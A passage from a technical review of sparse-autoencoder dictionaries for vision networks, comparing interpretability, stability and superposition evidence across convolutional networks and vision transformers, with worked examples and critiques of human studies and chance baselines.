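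All three differences are statistically significant. Dividing each test's $z$ value by the square root of the number of participants gives effect sizes of 0.27, 0.42 and 0.22, which are small to moderate. In the second experiment, the share of wrong answers fell from 23.8% to 14.9%.

Participants could sometimes use object class to pick the right image without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the nine weak images all show monkeys and one of the two new images also shows a monkey, a participant can pick the other. To remove this shortcut, the researchers chose weak images with the same or related ImageNet labels as the strong ones in the second and third experiments. The advantage of dictionary directions on ResNet50 grew, so the shortcut probably didn't cause it. However, the matching was imperfect, and the researchers still found questions that participants could answer from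 object class alone.

Dictionary directions were also easier to interpret in deeper layers, with correlations between depth and interpretability of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Setting a dictionary direction to zero affected the network's decisions about as much as setting its matching neuron to zero. The difference was not significant in ResNet50, and in VGG16 the directions mattered slightly more. This result is weaker than the 2024 abstract's claim that dictionary directions contribute more to the decision.

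These experiments show that a neuron's most common component is easier to interpret than the neuron itself. They don't establish how many of the other nine directions are interpretable, or whether the same would hold for a dictionary trained on a whole layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers some support from a third convolutional network, AlexNet, where neurons were harder to interpret than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Neither result involves SAEs. For the InceptionV1 dictionaries of Gorton and Bozoukov, the evidence of interpretability consists of examples and, for curves, drawn stimuli, with no human experiment.

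### How much people can guess

Matching object classes doesn't show how well people would score if they learned nothing about the unit. Colin and colleagues measured this baseline for a 2023 comparison of neurons, in which participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which give almost no information about what activates it.

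Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 answers from 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 answers from 46 people). The weak images alone helped participants somewhat, and more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32.

Colin and colleagues subtract these baselines from the published scores, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 and reverses the ranking. But the reversal depends on subtraction. Suppose people understand a fraction $q$ of the units, answer correctly for those, and otherwise do as well as the baseline $b$. Their accuracy is then $q + (1-q)b$, so

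$$q = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b}$$

This gives nearly the same result for ResNet-50 (57.5%) and ViT-B/32 (56.9%). The control is good evidence against the published ranking, but it only weakly supports the claim that the transformer is easier to interpret.

### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-choice question with two tasks that can't be answered by elimination. They applied these tasks to SAE features from supervised ViT-S and ViT-B models and from the Base versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. The features came from the TopK dictionaries described earlier, which used patch tokens, $k = 38$ and an expansion factor of 10.

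To compare features with similar roles, they used a fixed set of 559 ImageNet photographs and trained a classifier on each model. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, which gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine strongly activating images and a heatmap for each image. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. The heatmaps therefore show which pixels affect the feature, and these can differ from the pixels in the patch where it fires.

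In the localizability task, the participant clicks on a new image where the feature should be. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the fraction with a value below the map's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

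If 70% of the pixels are below average heat, a click on a pixel hotter than 94% of the image scores 0.9, and a click on one hotter than 35% scores 0.25. A pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance, but uniformly random clicks on this map would average 0.40.

In the semanticity task, the participant describes the feature in a few words and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and small crops around the hottest point of the nine images, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, and the table gives the scores, with localizability multiplied by 100:

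| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B beat the other four Base models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Reconstruction quality doesn't explain this, since SigLIP's dictionary explained the most variance (90%) but scored near the bottom, while ViT-B's explained 72%. The DINOv2 results show that confidence is also a poor guide, so judging a dictionary by how clear its features seem is unreliable.

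ViT-B's lead over CLIP is less certain than it appears in the table. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, while ViT-S fell to 69.2. ViT-B's lead over CLIP shrank from about 6 points to less than 2. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom.

The choice of images may also favour the supervised models, which were trained to sort photographs into labelled classes. The study selects features for their role in ImageNet classification and explains them with ImageNet photographs, so CLIP's features for cartoons or printed words would rarely appear. When a feature fires on the main object, participants could also score well just by clicking on that object. Repeating the test with uninformative examples would show how much this raises each model's score.

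Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of the scores was locality, which measures how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. It is 0 if the heat is even across the image and 1 if all of it falls on one pixel. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The correlation with localizability is partly suspect because both measures use the same RISE heatmaps, but locality also correlates with plausibility, which is scored by comparing words with image crops. Models in which the broad similarities between objects matched those people perceive also tended to score higher.

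Interpretability was not significantly correlated with benchmark accuracy. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for ImageNet accuracy, and between −0.54 and −0.77 for accuracy at labelling image regions. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't trade off against capability.

This conclusion seems too strong for six models. A correlation from six points has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant, so a moderate trade-off could easily go undetected. All the correlations with these two benchmarks were negative, as a trade-off would produce. The correlations with a third benchmark, which tests whether a model can identify which patches belong to the same object, were close to zero.

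The study also includes no convolutional network, so its scores can't be compared with those for ResNet50 and VGG16, which come from a different task and a different kind of dictionary.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A feature can make sense to people and still depend on the random numbers that started the SAE's training. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model with a different random seed. They counted a feature as stable if some feature in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it:

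| Model | Stable features | Localizability, all features | Localizability, stable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 64.6% | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 80.4% | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | 50.1% | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 71.4 | 74.3 |

A feature's best match among 7,680 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14, so a match above 0.5 is unlikely to occur by chance. But 0.5 is a loose threshold, because two directions with that similarity are 60 degrees apart. Even by this standard, half of CLIP's features had no counterpart in the second dictionary.

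Restricting the test to stable features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points. CLIP's score fell, so its unstable features were, if anything, easier to locate than its stable ones. DINOv2 had the most stable dictionary and the lowest localizability. A feature that people can interpret may therefore reflect only one of several reasonable ways to divide up CLIP's activations, and testing it on people won't show whether it would recur in another training run.

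## Comparing a convolutional network with a vision transformer

Gorton's dictionaries for InceptionV1 and Fry's for CLIP differ in training data, training task, layer, sparsity penalty and sampling, as well as network architecture. Several studies have removed some of these differences by applying the same method to both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The remaining differences are large enough to account for most of the gaps those studies found.

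### One recipe for two CLIP encoders

CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 seem well suited to this comparison because both were trained on the same data with the same loss. Suppose a researcher uses the same settings to train an SAE on each encoder's final image vectors, and finds that most of the ResNet features die while most of the ViT features remain active.

Both dictionaries would describe one pooled vector per image rather than grid positions or patch tokens, so the comparison would not show that the convolutional network has fewer features to find. For ViT-L/14, this vector is not part of the residual stream. It is the output of a linear map that reduces the CLS token from 1,024 entries to 768 so that CLIP can compare it with text.

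By that point, the two encoders have lost much of what distinguishes them. Most convolutional networks average their last feature map over positions, but Radford and colleagues gave CLIP's ResNet an attention layer that combines the grid into one vector, much as the CLS token gathers information from the patches. The channels' privileged basis is also gone, because CLIP's loss depends only on cosine similarities and wouldn't change if all the image and text vectors were rotated together. The encoders still differ in ability. Without training on ImageNet's labels, ResNet-50 classifies 59.6% of ImageNet images correctly and ViT-L/14 classifies 75.3% correctly.

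The ResNet's dead features could be due to the shared L1 setting rather than the architecture. By the λ/s argument, the same penalty suppresses features more strongly when the vectors are shorter, and the ResNet's vectors are shorter.

The same setting could also produce codes of very different density. With an expansion factor of 16, the ViT dictionary would have 12,288 features and the ResNet dictionary 16,384. If 20% of the ViT features and 2% of the ResNet features fired on an average image, L0 would be about 2,460 for the ViT and 330 for the ResNet. The ViT code would have about three times as many active entries as the vector it describes has dimensions, and the ResNet code about a third as many. Training could still have succeeded with a share of 20%, since *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar share for CLIP dictionaries that leave less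 than 10% of the variance unexplained. But comparing a dense code for one network with a much sparser code for the other wouldn't show which network is easier to describe sparsely.

The researcher could also look for features that the two networks share, by pairing features whose activations correlate across the same images. Such pairs are hard to judge without a chance level. Each feature has thousands of candidates in the other dictionary, and the best of them will correlate with it to some extent by luck. How much depends on how often the features fire. Suppose there are 10,000 images and 12,300 unrelated candidates, and every feature fires at equal strength on a few random images:

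| Images on which each feature fires | Best correlation expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, with a probability of about 70% |
| 5 | about 0.2 |

For dense features with bell-shaped activations, the highest correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.04. The same correlation can therefore be strong evidence that two dense features match but almost no evidence that two rare features do.

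### Tuned dictionaries for three CLIP encoders

CLIP's ResNet-50 can support a useful dictionary. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained L1 dictionaries on the final image vectors of ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, using CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They replaced dead features every ten epochs and tried several learning rates, penalties and expansion factors.

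Rao and colleagues named each feature after the word, from a vocabulary of 20,000, whose CLIP text vector was closest to the feature's decoder column. Fry had tried something similar without success. Rao and colleagues probably did better because they worked directly in the space where CLIP compares images with text, and because they had far more words to choose from than ImageNet's labels. Features with names such as "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep" fired on matching images from several datasets.

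To test whether the dictionaries keep the information needed for classification, they trained a linear classifier on the feature activations. The table compares its accuracy with that of a linear classifier on CLIP's own vectors:

| Encoder | Input | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP vector | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | SAE features | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
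| ViT-B/16 | CLIP vector | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | SAE features | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP vector | 83.9% | 55.6% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | SAE features | 83.6% | 55.6% | 98.1% | 86.0% |

The largest accuracy loss is 2.8 points, for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Relative to each encoder's original error rate, however, the SAE features add the most errors on that dataset for ViT-L/14, an increase of about 12%, compared with 9% for ResNet-50 and 6% for ViT-B/16. The loss also depends on the SAE's settings. When Rao and colleagues chose the best SAE separately for each dataset, ResNet-50's loss on CIFAR-100 fell from 2.8 points to 1.1.

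These accuracies are weak evidence about the dictionaries. The classifier uses the feature activations, not the reconstruction, so it could do well even if the decoder reconstructed badly. A wide layer of dense, uninterpretable features might support the same accuracy. For ResNet-50, Rao and colleagues chose the SAE whose reconstructions gave the best ImageNet accuracy, a rule that doesn't reward sparsity. That SAE had the weakest sparsity penalty and the largest expansion factor they tried, so a weaker penalty or a larger dictionary might have scored better.

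Rao and colleagues also ran a small human study on ResNet-50. Twenty-two people rated 15 SAE features and 9 coordinates of the CLIP vector on whether the images that activated each one most strongly had something in common, and the SAE features scored higher. The SAE features were drawn at random from groups with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned word, so the result doesn't depend on hand-picked examples, though 15 is a small sample of the 8,192 features. The study is useful evidence that people can interpret SAE features from a convolutional network, but it covered only pooled vectors and included no features from the transformers.

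### Class features in ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) also uses pooled vectors, but from networks trained to classify. Flovik fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For the ResNet, the input to the dictionary is the last feature map averaged over all positions, which has 512 entries. For the ViT, it is the CLS token after the last block, which has 768.

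The two autoencoders were trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and L1 coefficients (0.001 for the ResNet and 0.01 for the ViT). Neither encoder has a ReLU, so feature activations can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. L0 therefore isn't a useful measure of their sparsity. The code also doesn't limit the length of the decoder columns, so the L1 penalty may have done little to enforce sparsity.

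In the ResNet, each class had one dominant feature. Flovik used these features to edit the weights of the final classifier. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from coordinate $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the feature's decoder column, the edit that suppresses the feature is

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely changed the other classes. A less specific feature responded to towers, and suppressing it hurt the petrol pump class but not the church class, probably because the network has other evidence for churches. Class suppression worked about as well on the ViT.

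This similarity is only weak evidence about architecture. Fine-tuning on ten classes tends to produce a separate direction for each class in both networks, and the vectors come from just before the classifier. Almost any method for finding common directions there should find the classes.

For each image, Flovik calculated the value of $\alpha$ at which the correct class's score, without its bias, reaches zero. A simple linear formula predicted this value fairly well for the ResNet but poorly for the ViT. Flovik suggests that the ViT has a more curved representation and spreads its confidence over more classes.

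Another possible explanation is that the edit depends on the coordinate system. Suppose class A has weights (1, 0), class B has weights (0, 1) and the feature's direction is (1, 0). With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes class A's score and leaves class B's score unchanged. Rotating everything by 45 degrees doesn't change what the network computes, but the feature's direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the same edit cuts both classes' scores by 71%. ResNet-18's channels are a privileged basis and the ViT's residual stream has none, so the edit could behave differently in the two networks even if their representations were equally curved. Repeating the test after a random rotation of the ViT's coordinates would show how much this matters.

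### Spatial vectors from five networks

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) come closer to a matched comparison in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained dictionaries on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and three transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT). The main dictionaries have an expansion factor of 5 and use spatial vectors from ImageNet, with 49 per image for ConvNeXt and 196 for DINOv2. They standardised every coordinate of the activations so that differences in overall scale don't change the effect of a penalty.

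Their main concern is stability, meaning how closely two dictionaries agree when only the random seed changes. They pair each direction $d_i$ in one dictionary with a different direction $d'_{\pi(i)}$ in the other, choosing the pairing that gives the highest average similarity:

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\cos(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)})|$$

Across ConvNeXt, DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT, SAEs reconstructed the activations better than older dictionary methods but were less stable. Instability is therefore not peculiar to transformers. For DINOv2, with 2,000 features of which about 200 are active on each token, the detailed results were:

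| Dictionary | Variance explained | Dead features | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 83.9% | 0% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 2% | 0.93 |

An average stability of about 0.5 could mean that roughly half the features return in a second run and half are new, as Fel and colleagues interpret it, or that every feature returns with its direction turned by 57 degrees. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on a particular feature, and a histogram of the similarities would distinguish the two cases.

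The relaxed archetypal SAE is their remedy. It builds every decoder direction out of typical activation vectors. They first group the training vectors into 32,000 clusters with centres $c_j$, and then learn

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j + r_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1, \quad \|r_i\| \le \delta$$

The sum is a weighted average of cluster centres, and $r_i$ allows a small deviation from that average. An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere, including where the network never produces activations.

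Part of the gain in stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the code printed in the paper, each direction begins as a single cluster centre, so two runs with the same centres begin with the same dictionary. The directions are also more alike than those of an ordinary SAE. About 17% of a typical direction's squared length lies along one axis that the whole dictionary shares, compared with 0.7% for TopK. These figures are the inverses of the stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report, 5.9 and 141.6. Directions with a large shared part will match better across runs even when they represent different things.

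Another test compares the dictionaries with the networks' own classifiers. For each class, it finds the dictionary direction most similar to that class's weights in the final layer, and averages the similarities. These are the scores for the smallest and largest dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Features | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 512 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| TopK | about 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
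| Relaxed archetypal, δ = 1 | 512 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Relaxed archetypal, δ = 1 | about 32,000 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The scores do not differ consistently between architectures. The ViT scores between the two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, with large TopK dictionaries, but below both with large archetypal dictionaries. At 512 features, ConvNeXt's score is closer to the ViT's than to ResNet-50's.

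The scores also have different chance levels, because random directions overlap more in a narrower space. For vectors of width 768, the best of 512 random directions would score about 0.11 and the best of 32,000 about 0.15. For ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, the corresponding scores are about 0.07 and 0.09. If the ViT is 768 wide, its small TopK dictionary scores barely above chance. The classifiers may also use different vectors. ResNet-50 classifies the average of the grid positions, so its class weights apply to the same kind of vector as the dictionary. A standard ViT classifies the CLS token, so a dictionary trained on patches is less likely to match its class weights.

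Fel and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary can separate known objects. They made collages of four objects from sets of 9 to 20, ran them through each network and trained a dictionary on the pooled vectors, with one feature per object. Using its best feature for each object, the TopK SAE detected the objects with 81.5% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 81.4% to 83.3% for the three transformers. A feature that never fires would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The archetypal SAE without the relaxation scored 96.3% for ResNet-50 and 94.8% to 96.2% for the transformers. On this task, the dictionary method made a much larger difference than the architecture. But the dictionaries had at most 20 features for vectors with hundreds of entries, so the test doesn't show which architecture suits a large sparse dictionary.

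### A fair test

Someone could run a better comparison with networks that already exist. CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 share their training data and loss, and with 224-pixel images both produce a 7×7 grid near the end:

| | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | last feature map | patch tokens entering the last block |
| Grid | 7×7 | 7×7 |
| Width | 2,048 | 768 |
| Vectors over ImageNet | 62.7 million | 62.7 million |
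| ImageNet accuracy without training on its labels | about 60% | about 63% |

The two networks should be trained with the same loss, because Stevens and colleagues found features in CLIP, such as one for Brazil, that they couldn't find in DINOv2. The layer and token type should also match, because Joseph and colleagues found that sparsity in CLIP varies with both. In this pair, the ResNet's image vector and the ViT's CLS token have similar roles. The ResNet's attention pooling gathers information from its last feature map into the image vector, and attention in the ViT's last block gathers information from the patch tokens into the CLS token.

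Before training, the researcher should subtract each network's mean activation and divide by a single number per network, chosen so that the average squared length is the same for both. Standardising every coordinate, as Fel and colleagues did, would let rarely firing channels in a ReLU network dominate the reconstruction error at the positions where they fire, because their activations there are many standard deviations from the mean. But in a transformer, a single scale lets a few extreme coordinates dominate the error. Running the test both ways would show whether the result depends on this choice.

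The widths still differ, so "the same dictionary size" can mean the same expansion factor or the same number of features. An expansion factor of 8 gives 16,384 features for the ResNet and 6,144 for the ViT. Training a second set of dictionaries with 16,384 features each would show whether any difference between the networks comes from the number of features.

The next step is to plot explained variance against L0 for each network, for instance with TopK at $k$ = 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* plots such curves for five dictionary methods on four image-text models, with BatchTopK slightly ahead of the other SAEs. For the ResNet and the ViT, the curves would show how many active features it takes to explain, say, 80% of the variance. A curve for principal components would help interpret the result.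 If the ResNet's activations vary mainly along a few directions, any method will reconstruct them easily, and a good SAE score won't mean they are sparse.

Explained variance may matter more to one network than the other, so the researcher should also run the rest of CLIP on each reconstruction and measure the loss of accuracy. To compare dead features, both dictionaries need the same $k$ and the same uniformly sampled positions. The researcher should report results for outlier tokens separately, because these tokens could improve the ViT's average even if ordinary patches are no easier to describe.

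Because the two networks share a grid, the researcher can compare their features by correlating activations at the same position in the same image. Their decoder directions can't be compared because they belong to different spaces. Training several SAEs per network with different seeds provides an upper reference point for agreement, since dictionaries for different networks are unlikely to agree better than dictionaries for the same network.

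Shuffling the images for one network provides the chance level. The grid positions should stay in place during the shuffle, so that the baseline includes matches that arise only because, for example, both features prefer the top of the picture. With $r$ for the average best correlation, a simple score is

$$M = \frac{r_{\text{between networks}} - r_{\text{shuffled}}}{r_{\text{between seeds}} - r_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

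If the average is 0.45 between networks, 0.7 between seeds and 0.2 after shuffling, $M$ is 0.5. A stricter version would shuffle images only within each ImageNet class, so that two features that respond to different parts of a dog wouldn't count as similar just because both fire on dogs. Features that fire on only a few images should be left out, since they can match perfectly by chance.

A test of the matched features with human participants would need a baseline with uninformative images, because people guessed correctly more often for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32 when they had almost no information about the unit.

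One network of each kind still wouldn't be enough, because two convolutional networks can differ as much as ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 did in the classifier test. CLIP comes in several ResNet and transformer versions, so the same test could cover more than one of each, pairing the larger ResNets with the stronger transformers. Their grids and widths vary, which makes the matching less exact. But if the ResNets differ from one another as much as they differ from the transformers, there would be little reason to attribute the difference to architecture.

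## What the dictionaries show about superposition

Gorton turned to SAEs because many InceptionV1 neurons respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the usual explanation. The SAEs found features that are easier to describe than those neurons. But a layer can have such features without being in superposition, so it helps to separate three claims: single neurons are polysemantic, feature directions don't coincide with single neurons (misalignment), and the layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

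### What counts as evidence for each claim

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two unrelated features, with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each feature activates both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic and neither feature is aligned with a neuron. Yet there is no superposition. Two features fit in two dimensions, and a linear map recovers their strengths exactly from the neurons' activations $x_1$ and $x_2$:

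$$f_1 = \frac{2x_1 - x_2}{3}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{2x_2 - x_1}{3}$$

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The features may be at right angles to one another but not line up with neurons, the layer may represent them nonlinearly, or it may combine simpler parts without having separate features. The first is unlikely in InceptionV1, because its channels can't be negative after the ReLU, and two directions without negative entries are at right angles only if they share no channel. Features that do share a channel must overlap, as (2, 1) and (1, 2) do, although overlap alone isn't superposition.

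The converse does hold. If a layer has more features than neurons and every feature activates at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature.

| Observation | Polysemanticity | Misalignment | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's strongest images show unrelated things | direct evidence | weak evidence | none |
| A feature's direction has weight on many channels | weak evidence | direct evidence | none |
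| A neuron contributes to several unrelated features | direct evidence | direct evidence | none |
| The dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions | none | none | none |
| More features than dimensions recur across training runs and separately affect later layers | implied | implied | strong evidence |

Many of Gorton's features for the whole of mixed3b have weight in several branches, so they are evidence of misalignment. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size before training, so the size is not evidence of anything.

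Overlap between dictionary features doesn't help either. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension feature $i$ has to itself with

$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^4}{\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, build on this measure. It equals 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others and falls as overlaps grow. For the three directions in a plane in the earlier worked example, it is 0.58, 0.70 and 0.70, for a total of 1.97. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions. Gorton's dictionary for the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 768 features on 96 channels, so their average can't exceed 0.125, whatever InceptionV1 represents. The same limit applies to 768 random directions.

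Evidence of superposition in that branch would require at least 97 features that recur when the SAE is retrained from a different seed, are not combinations of a smaller set, and each have their own effect on the next layer when removed. Neither Gorton nor Fry reports how many features meet these conditions.

### The double curve

The most detailed test of a single polysemantic neuron concerns neuron 359 of mixed3b. The Circuits project had classified it as a double curve detector, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton found that, of the three SAE features with the largest weights on this neuron, one detects a curve facing left, another detects a curve facing right, and the third responds to both, much like the neuron itself.

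Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 coefficients. As the coefficient rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the left-curve and right-curve features grew. An L1 penalty generally shrinks activations, so shrinkage alone can't explain why the single-curve activations grew. The SAE must have moved part of the description from the double-curve feature to the other two.

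One reading is that the network represents two separate curves, that neuron 359 contributes to both, and that a strong enough penalty separates them. The other is that the network uses the double curve as a single feature, and the penalty forces the SAE to split it.

A small example shows why the experiment can't settle this. Let the first of three channels be neuron 359, and suppose that a left curve produces the vector (1, 1, 0) and a right curve produces (1, 0, 1). A double-curve feature with direction (1, 0, 0) can supply any share of the first channel, and a left-curve feature can supply the rest of the vector. Every row below reconstructs the left curve perfectly:

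| Double-curve activation | Left-curve activation | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62λ |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The penalty is smallest when the double-curve feature is inactive, so raising λ pushes the SAE towards the last row. The double-curve activation falls and the left-curve activation grows, as in Gorton's SAEs. This happens because one long vector incurs a smaller penalty than two shorter ones at right angles. But the penalty doesn't depend on which parts the next layer uses, so the same pattern would appear under both readings. The example also has no more features than channels, so even a complete split wouldn't show superposition.

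The experiment shows that mixed3b distinguishes the two curves, because no penalty could separate them if left and right curves always produced identical vectors. The difference must lie in other neurons that fire alongside neuron 359, which supports misalignment. Interpreting the curves as two separate features also seems more plausible, since mixed3b has other neurons that each detect a curve at a single orientation. A direct test would remove the double-curve feature and the two single-curve features in turn, and compare the effects on mixed4a.

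The evidence also covers only one neuron and three penalties, with a single SAE for each penalty. A feature's highest activation may come from one unusual image, and Gorton doesn't explain how to identify the "analogous" features in different SAEs. Training SAEs with several seeds at each penalty would show how much of the trend comes from the penalty.

### Neurons in a residual stream

Fry ran a different test on CLIP's CLS token. In mixed3b, where a ReLU acts on each channel, a feature aligned with a channel is nearly the same as that neuron. CLIP's residual stream has no neurons, so Fry compared features with the neurons in the MLP block's hidden layer. Each of these neurons, when active, adds a fixed direction to the token. If a feature aligns with that direction, the neuron can help activate it, although attention and other neurons may also contribute.

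The Large model has 4,096 such neurons in each block, but the residual stream has only 1,024 dimensions, so the neurons' output directions must overlap. A feature can therefore align with several neurons at once.

For each feature outside the large cluster of rarely firing ones, Fry computed the highest cosine similarity between its encoder direction and any neuron's output direction in the MLP block just before the SAE. Random vectors scored between 0.08 and 0.14, consistent with the theoretical expected maximum of about 0.11 for 4,096 random directions in 1,024 dimensions. About half of the features scored above this range. For most of those, fewer than five neurons had a similarity above 0.14.

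Features that pass the threshold are more similar to a neuron than chance would predict, but they can still be poorly aligned with it. Two directions with a similarity of 0.14 are 82 degrees apart, and only 2% of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's output. To show how many features nearly coincide with a neuron, Fry would need to count those above a higher threshold such as 0.7, where 49% of the squared length lies along the neuron's output.

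MLP neurons can contribute to a feature even if its similarity with each of them is low. If 100 neurons with output directions at right angles to one another contribute equally to a feature, its similarity with each is only 0.1, which is within the random range. This may be why Fry found no alignment with earlier MLP blocks, even though those blocks write to the same residual stream.

Fry suggested that half of the features align because about half of the information in the token comes from the latest MLP block. But the share of features above a threshold needn't match the share of information from that block. Using encoder directions also complicates the comparison, because training adjusts them to reduce interference between features. Decoder directions would be a more natural match for what each neuron adds to the token, because they show what each feature adds. A better baseline would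 use random vectors that vary in the same directions as real CLS tokens.

Fry also looked at the images that most strongly activated the MLP neurons and found that each neuron typically responded to three or four unrelated subjects. This is informal evidence of polysemanticity, while the similarity test suggests that many features are misaligned. Neither result shows that the CLS token represents more than 1,024 features.

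### Features that are combinations of others

A large dictionary can also arise when an SAE stores combinations of a few properties. In feature splitting, one feature in a smaller dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Gorton's feature for boundaries with fur on one side could be an example. If the layer represents boundaries and fur as directions at right angles, a single combined feature has an L1 penalty of 1.41λ, compared with 2λ for two features of strength 1, the same reduction as in the double-curve example.

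Suppose the 5×5 branch of mixed3b represented 24 shapes and 32 textures, each as a separate direction. These 56 directions would fit at right angles in the branch's 96 dimensions. An SAE with one feature for every pairing of shape and texture would need 768 features, the size of Gorton's dictionary. All 768 could be easy to interpret even though the branch wasn't in superposition.

Suppose a dictionary has separate features for striped left curves, plain left curves, striped right curves and plain right curves. If these features are combinations of texture and curve type, the direction for a striped left curve minus that for a plain left curve should be close to the direction for a striped right curve minus that for a plain right curve. Researchers could search a dictionary for such patterns before treating its features as independent.

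### Curved families of features

Some properties, such as the orientation of a curve, vary continuously. A network might represent the values of such a property as points on a manifold (a smooth curve or surface) instead of giving each value its own direction.

An SAE can then report many features for one property. Suppose a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle in two dimensions, and an SAE with one active feature per vector describes it using evenly spaced directions:

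| Directions around the circle | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |

More directions always improve the reconstruction, so the SAE can learn 16 features in a plane that contains one continuous property, even though two coordinates that can be negative would describe it exactly.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have developed this objection in detail. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features jointly provides coordinates for the whole manifold. In shattering, separate features cover separate regions. In dilution, many partly redundant features cover overlapping regions.

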